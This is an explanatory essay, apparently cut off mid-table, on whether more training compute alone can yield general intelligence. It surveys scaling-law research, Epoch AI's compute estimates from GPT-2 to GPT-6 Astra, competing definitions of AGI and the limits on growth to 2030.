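# Can More Computing Power Alone Produce General Intelligence? The Evidence Since GPT-2

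## What the claim says and the terms it uses

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time after training on a very large collection of human writing. The company OpenAI announced them in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Over those four years, the basic method of predicting the next piece of text stayed the same, while the computation used for training grew by a factor of thousands. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph plausibly and do little else. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some forecasters reasoned that if more computing power had achieved this much, even more might produce AGI. Critics answered that this was brute force, and that good test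 scores are a poor guide to whether a machine can handle new problems.

### How training works

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. The model takes in a stretch of text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text is called pretraining, and the resulting model is called a base model.

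A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Post-training makes a reasoning model work through a problem at length before it answers. The computation it uses to produce its answer is called test-time compute.

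Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In the simplest designs, every parameter is used to process every token, so the total grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text means a hundred times the compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). "More compute" therefore usually means more data as well.

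Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a text of *N* tokens it is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs one bit, one eighth costs three bits, and certainty costs nothing. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes how the number falls during training, counting in bits per character. Random guessing costs 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" brings the figure to about 5, and spelling to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2. People who play the same guessing game get to about 0.7. The later gains look tiny and are hard to win: a model that always knew whether "he" or "she" fits the person in a story would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits.

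Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the top models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them (saturation). If the questions or close copies appear in the training data (contamination), a high score may only reflect memorization.

### Where the idea came from

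The month after GPT-2 appeared, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. It concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (Sutton, 2019). His first example is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search. Researchers who had spent years building human chess knowledge into their programs complained that "brute force" may have won this time but was not a general strategy. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, and so did speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, according to Sutton, hand-built knowledge helped at first but then stopped producing gains, and search and learning overtook it as computation got cheaper.

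Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives advice about which kinds of method to pursue. It does not say that one existing method plus more hardware will reach general intelligence. Sutton even ends by wishing for agents that "can discover like we can", which does not quite fit a model that learns from what people have already written down.

Branwen went further in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. For example, a small network can store a table of sums, but no table covers every sum on the internet, and at some point a procedure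 for adding takes up less room than the answers. Branwen contrasts this with a "weak" hypothesis, attributed to the rival laboratory DeepMind, that general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers find piece by piece, using compute to help them search.

Branwen qualified even the strong version of the claim, calling GPT "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI.

### The three links

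The case for compute is a chain of three claims:

1. More training compute lowers loss.
2. Lower loss raises benchmark scores.
3. Higher benchmark scores amount to progress toward general intelligence.

Eight months after GPT-4's release, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) published *Will scaling work?*, a debate over all three between an invented Believer and Skeptic.

The step from compute to loss is the best supported, because researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. Its simplest form is *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to experiments. Each tenfold rise in compute therefore reduces the loss by the same proportion, so improvement is steady but requires ever larger increases in compute. Patel's Skeptic objects that there is too little data. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would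 need about 10^35 FLOP, and hence some 100,000 times more good text than seems to exist. The Believer replies that models will generate their own training material, for instance by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. In 2023 neither side had public evidence that this worked at scale. Branwen had already listed the shortage of text as a reason for doubt, along with the possibility that the curves would flatten.

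Branwen argues that lower loss should bring better scores because once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, its remaining errors are failures of understanding, such as a story in which a dead man talks or ice cream melts in the freezer. To remove those errors, the model has to learn how the world works. Branwen concedes a weakness in this argument. Loss is an average, so a model might keep lowering it by learning more facts and turns of phrase without reasoning any better. The formula also did not predict which abilities would appear at which loss, and Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what future, larger models would learn.

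Patel's Skeptic challenges this link more forcefully, arguing that models already predicted text better than people do but were plainly less intelligent. This refutes the careless version of the argument, which equates human-level loss with human-level thought. It is a weaker objection to Branwen's own version, which concerns a hypothetical model that matches a person on every string. The difference matters because a model can predict better than people on average by knowing more trivia, yet still do worse on the few sentences that require thought.

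Most critics dispute that high test scores show general intelligence. The Skeptic picks questions at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and finds items such as who was US president when Bill Clinton was born. A model trained on the internet has probably seen the answer. François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the test-building foundation ARC Prize, argues more generally that a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a task. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe a less obvious problem, in which a strength masks a missing ability. For example, a model that can take in a whole software project at once appears to remember the project, but it keeps no memory of it for later sessions.

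The Believer replies that scores have risen together across many kinds of test, and that it would be odd for progress to hit a hard ceiling between mediocre and advanced reasoning. This is a fair challenge to the critics, but it doesn't establish that the scores measure generality.

### Two readings of "alone"

On the strict reading, the same training method is enough to produce general intelligence if it is given more training compute and matching data. For example, someone who holds this view might enlarge GPT-3's network and training text until the compute has grown a millionfold, change nothing else, and expect general intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation calls this approach "pretraining scaling" and treats it as the dominant one in AGI research from 2019 to 2024.

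On the loose reading, more compute in any form is enough, while methods improve in the ordinary way. Patel made this kind of forecast when he put a 70% chance on "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" producing AGI by 2040. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often combine it with the amount of compute used into a single quantity called effective compute. If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute and also finds a method that needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold. This measure is useful for drawing trend lines, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from better methods.

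If the strict reading is true, so is the loose one, but not vice versa. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates the difference. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it came out of the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. It is also a reasoning model, and other models had a significant role in supervising its training. Supporters of the loose reading can count its successes as evidence, but supporters of the strict reading can do so only if someone shows that the base model would have achieved them without further help.

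Evidence against the strict reading can also fail to refute the loose one. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that base models cannot generalise to tasks unlike anything in their training data, and that reasoning at test time was "the key innovation" that changed this. If that is right, pretraining alone could not have been enough. But test-time reasoning also uses compute, so the argument does not refute the loose reading. That reading may be too hard to refute, because "ordinary" improvement is a vague term. If AGI arrived after five more innovations of that size, someone could still attribute it to compute.

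### Three definitions of general intelligence

The chain also lacks an agreed end point. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on how well a system performs most kinds of work with little supervision, regardless of how it acquired its skills. Fortune (2026) paraphrased "most" as "all", a small change in wording that sets a far higher bar.

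Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at a well-educated adult: an AGI has to equal or surpass such a person both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists drew from a century of test results. Ten abilities carry 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
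- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a total score of 100%. They deliberately exclude economic value, since the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They also warn against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

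Chollet defines general intelligence in terms of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an AGI as a system that could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The formal version measures how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the new tasks differ from the old. By this measure, if two students get the same mark but one needed a tenth of the lessons, that student is more intelligent. A machine that does very well on a test after a million practice problems has demonstrated skill, but perhaps not intelligence.

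Astra gets a different verdict from each. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and its scoring compares the number of moves a player needs with the number that people needed on first contact. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored as high as 99.9%, and at its maximum effort setting it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Those figures depend on the harness, the software around a model that sets what it sees, remembers and can use. They come from a harness that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves; with the foundation's standard one, the best score was 62.7%. So in the favourable setup Astra passes this test of efficient learning. (By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page had GPT-6.2 at 100%, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.)

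吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. Neither test directly measures the labour market, but the scores are hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most jobs. The consultancy Forrester writes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that whatever Astra learns in a session "dies with the run", so it would presumably lose most of the marks for long-term memory storage in the battery of abilities.

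People who had seen the same results therefore disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

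The dispute over whether AI systems are already AGI began before Astra. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they were, because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a battery of human abilities or on learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic definitions because evidence that AI was taking over people's work was lacking. One person did the scoring, and nobody else has repeated it yet.

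## Estimates of training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-6

For most of the models in dispute, nobody outside the companies that built them knows exactly how much compute went into training. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to work out its training compute with a simple calculation, but it did not do so for GPT-4 or its later flagship models. Most of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 AI models, and some of these figures are much more reliable than others.

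### Three ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, prefers to count operations where it can. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

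$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, *N* is the number of parameters each token uses.

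The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed, and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach. Utilization in large runs is usually 30–50% because chips spend much of the run waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can be used to check one method against the other. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster could have done at most about 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch AI's estimate from parameters and tokens is 3.8 × 10^25, which implies 38% utilization. That is well inside the usual range, so the two methods agree when a company publishes its details.

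If there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its score. When Epoch tested this on models with known compute, hiding one at a time, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The worst case it lists is DeepSeek-v2, for which the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch did not apply the method to reasoning models because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

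This third method infers compute from scores, so its estimates will agree with scores by construction and can't show whether compute raises them. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of that kind of analysis.

Each entry in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10, and "speculative" a factor of 31. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that a confident estimate needs specific details from a reliable source, such as a technical paper that gives the number of chips and days. An estimate based on a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast would be "likely". The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the running time. Taken literally, the label gives GPT-4 a range from about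 twice GPT-3's compute to two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's. The true uncertainty is probably smaller (another of Epoch's lists puts GPT-4 in a middle category, "low-precision"), but the second digit of any of these numbers is unreliable.

### The figures

The table's figures for models since 2025 come partly from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces the top entries in Epoch's database, with values rounded to a tenth of an order of magnitude.

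| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1–4 × 10^21 | 1/20,000 to 1/5,000 | Known size, unknown number of tokens |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1/70 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | Secondhand reports of hardware and time |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 19 | Undisclosed; an older estimate was 6.4 × 10^25 |
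| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | Epoch's estimate |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10^25 | 3 | Undisclosed; Epoch's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 45 | Epoch's estimate; chip count public |

Estimates of the jump in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 range from about 5,000-fold to 20,000-fold. Most of the disagreement is about GPT-2. OpenAI published its size, about 1.5 billion parameters, but not how many times it went over its training text, so the number of training tokens, *D* in the formula, is a guess. If GPT-2 processed around 220 billion tokens, its compute was 2 × 10^21 FLOP and the ratio is 10,000. Twice as many tokens would halve the ratio. Epoch AI implied a ratio of 10,000 in 2024, when it compared the step from GPT-4 to a run 10,000 times larger with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*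 equates 10^27 FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training, which would put the ratio nearer 20,000. These differences matter little because even a "confident" estimate could be off by a factor of two either way.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently inferred from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's later analysis of OpenAI's spending used evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that gives a range of 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The old estimate is about half the low end of this range, and Epoch AI's database now lists a figure roughly six times the old one. Estimates based on scores will be too low for any model that scores poorly for its size, and these are the models a sceptic about scaling would want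 to know about.

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that Epoch AI's estimate for Astra was about 940 septillion calculations, or 9.4 × 10^26, the highest in the database. Public information about the hardware makes this plausible. OpenAI told Axios that the run took place at its Stargate site in Texas. Of the Stargate projects in Texas that Epoch tracks, only the one at Abilene was operating by mid-2026. In the first months of that year, it had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That is consistent with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would need 109 days to do 9.4 × 10^26 operations. They would need 145 days at 30% and 87 days at 50%. These are normal lengths for a large run. The calculation shows only that the estimate is plausible, because the same chips could have done more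 operations by running for twice as long or using faster low-precision arithmetic.

The model with the highest estimate also may not be the largest run, because about half of the 1,102 models Epoch counts as notable (for instance because they set a record or had many users) have no compute figure. According to Our World in Data, many of those missing are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is absent, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its use at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents (hardware that does the work of one H100) at the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as xAI's successor SpaceXAI. With that much hardware, Anthropic may well have trained something as large as Grok 4.

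What counts as training is also getting harder to define. For years, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, but reinforcement learning for reasoning models has increased post-training's share. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises another question: if a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, should the smaller model's total include the compute used to train the larger one? There is no agreed answer, and the choice can change the estimate for a modern model.

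### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 per year, based on exponential curves fitted to several overlapping groups of models. For all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, the factor was 4.1 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). For frontier models, those among the ten largest when they came out, it was 5.3 over the whole period but about 4.2 after 2018.

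Training compute for language models grew much faster for a while, averaging about 9.5 times a year over the whole period from mid-2017. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, it grew 8 to 11 times a year, depending on which estimate for GPT-2 is used. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems in the rest of AI. They caught up around the time of GPT-3, and after that compute for the largest ones grew about fivefold a year. Some of the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 therefore came from using hardware on a scale that other parts of AI had already reached. Because that catch-up can't be repeated, extrapolating from the GPT series could overstate later growth.

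The rate is sensitive to some of Epoch's choices. Epoch left two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of the calculation for recent frontier models because they spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch also tested its rate by projecting forward from GPT-3 to March 2023. Fourfold annual growth predicted a largest model of 10^25 FLOP and fivefold growth predicted 3 × 10^25, while GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. This was not an independent test, because the fitted data included GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, the rates ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the estimate for GPT-4 but is too wide to be much help in deciding how large a data center to build.

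Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Their product is a little under the direct estimate of 4.2, mainly because Epoch's data has different gaps for each factor. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter.

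Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth indefinitely. Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, so beyond a certain length a company would do better to start later with the improved ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, companies would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

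Growth may already have slowed. Astra used 45 times GPT-4's compute and came out three and a half years later, which is a growth factor of roughly 3 per year. If the record had grown by a factor of 4 per year since GPT-4, it would have reached 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and at a factor of 5 it would have reached 5.9 × 10^27. Astra used about a third of the first figure and a sixth of the second. Epoch's 2025 article on GPT-5 noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 used a little over twice as much.

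I would not lean hard on the slowdown, though.

The comparison rests on two numbers, and one is a loose estimate. If GPT-4 used a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, the growth rate would rise back to 4 times a year. An undisclosed model larger than Astra would also raise it. Trends fitted to many models still show faster growth. Our World in Data reports 4.3 times a year for notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI reports about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, though both averages include the years of fast growth before GPT-4.

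### What the money buys

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models from their hardware and energy use, and found that it rose by a factor of 2.4 a year. Compute grew faster than cost because each operation got cheaper. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch's article on GPT-5.

Those figures, like the ones in the table, cover only the final run. A company first tests methods in many smaller runs, which together use more compute than the final one. In its study of chip users, Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments. It also estimates that OpenAI's fleet had reached 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and serving users. By the arithmetic above, Astra's training used the equivalent of about a seventh of that fleet. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion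 on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

These estimates measure the effort that went into a model, not its ability. In the table, GPT-5 used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute, yet it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Not all of the compute goes into making a model more capable, either. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying of Astra that "so much of [its] compute goes into safety and alignment".

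### Can the growth continue to 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Estimated supply or condition | Largest run (FLOP) |
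|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Modern chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would run short first. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data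 centers together were drawing about 20 gigawatts at the time.

Patel's Skeptic worried that data would limit scaling. Epoch put the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens of unique text, some 30 times the largest known training set. The standard advice is to enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the text supports 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. This falls short of Epoch's target. To close the gap, Epoch counts on images, video and audio, which it expects to triple the supply, and it treats text written by AI models as a possible bonus. The Skeptic's requirement was far larger, at 10^35 FLOP. Even the most generous figure in the data row is 500 times too small for that, so Epoch's result does not answer the Skeptic's objection.

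Latency, the least familiar of the four constraints, sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size, however many chips a company owns. Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait for the previous one to update the model's parameters. Engineers can make each step process more text, but beyond a certain point the model learns little from the extra text. Epoch worked through an extreme case, a network of data centers on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre around the United States. Signals would take 110 milliseconds per step, allowing 240 million steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens a step, that is still enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance would not be the obstacle.

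Two years later, construction is ahead of the low end of this forecast. Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were possible by 2030, and it already lists one of about 1.1 gigawatts, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle at a capital cost of about $35 billion. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, it would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The study's target requires nearly 20 million, at one site or several.

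The supply of chips looks adequate as well. If a single company could get a fifth of the world's AI chips, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million delivered by late 2025. In late 2026, it reported that new capacity had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million around the end of 2027.

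These comparisons make the forecast look slightly more accurate than it is. A data center doesn't always run at full capacity, and Epoch AI cautions that a whole site is not necessarily devoted to one training run. Money could also become the limit. The 2024 study did not address whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. In June 2026, Epoch found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These companies can borrow, however, and two months later Epoch judged in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

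The training runs themselves have lagged. To get from Astra to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, record training compute would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. If it kept growing 3-fold a year, as it has since GPT-4, it would reach about 10^29 FLOP, half the target, which is a small miss by the standards of these estimates. The next step may be larger, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. With the same kind of chip and a run of the same length, that would give just under 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 180 times GPT-4's training compute.

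## Scaling-law experiments and the charge of brute force

More chips are worth buying only if the extra compute makes models better. Researchers can test directly whether it lowers loss by training many models that differ in size, data or length of training and fitting a scaling law to the results. The two best-known studies of this kind, published in 2020 and 2022, both found that more compute lowers loss, but they reached different conclusions about how to divide compute between model size and training data.

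### Kaplan's power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which appeared four months before GPT-3, reported on a long series of training runs. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of network behind all the GPT models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The smallest network had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team also varied the shape of the networks, the length of the passages they could see, and the amount of text they processed between parameter updates.

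Shape turned out to matter very little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

*L*, *N*, *D* and *C* again stand for loss, parameters, training tokens and compute. *N* excludes the parameters that store the vocabulary and word positions, *D* is the number of tokens in the training set, each counted once, and *C* is compute split in the best possible way between a larger network and more text. The three constants with a subscript *c* are fitted values with no deeper meaning, since they change with the choice of tokens. Each law holds only while the other two quantities are plentiful.

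The exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. For compute, take a 70-fold rise, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

$$70^{-0.05}\approx 0.81$$

With a scaling exponent of 0.05, using 70 times the compute reduces the loss by about 19%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or a little over a million.

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of a bend. The models had trained only on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with their loss on web pages, remaining higher by a roughly constant amount. This is evidence of a narrow kind of generality, because all the data was text written by people.

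Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss curve had to flatten eventually, since no model can predict every next word of a text. Their own laws were also inconsistent at large scale, because they recommended increasing data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, three times GPT-3's training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that the loss would level off there or earlier. GPT-4 used about 24 times that estimate, and its loss still fit a curve, presumably in part because researchers had by then revised their estimates of how much text a model needs.

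### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues advised laboratories to use most of any new compute to make networks larger, with *N* growing as *C*^0.73 and *D* as *C*^0.27. Given ten times the compute, a laboratory would build a network 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The advice follows from another of Kaplan's findings, that larger networks learn more from each token. It looks wrong at first, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because in the formulas above loss falls faster with data than with parameters. DeepMind, for example, put size first in Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but trained on the same amount of text as the smaller GPT-3.

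Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested again how best to split compute between model size and training text. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the total compute at nine different levels and varied the model size at each. The loss at each level was lowest at an intermediate size, between small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on very little. As compute rose, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, each roughly as *C*^0.5. Ten times the compute should therefore be used for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

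They also fitted one formula to all the runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink. Because the exponents are similar, it is wasteful to shrink one term while the other stays large.

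Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers lower it towards the end of a run so the model can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and used the loss partway through to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. But a long run stopped early does worse than a run scheduled to end at that point, and this distorted their estimate of the trade-off between model size and training data. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

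DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens. On the academic exam MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the way of splitting text into tokens and the mix of data, and it had only these two large runs to compare.

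Chinchilla complicates the case for compute alone. It confirmed that loss falls predictably with scale, but it also outperformed Gopher without using more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as OpenAI used.

### Repairs to the Chinchilla formula

The constants DeepMind published for the formula turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's runs by reading the position and colour of each dot on a chart in the original PDF, then refitted the formula.

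| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | about 70 |
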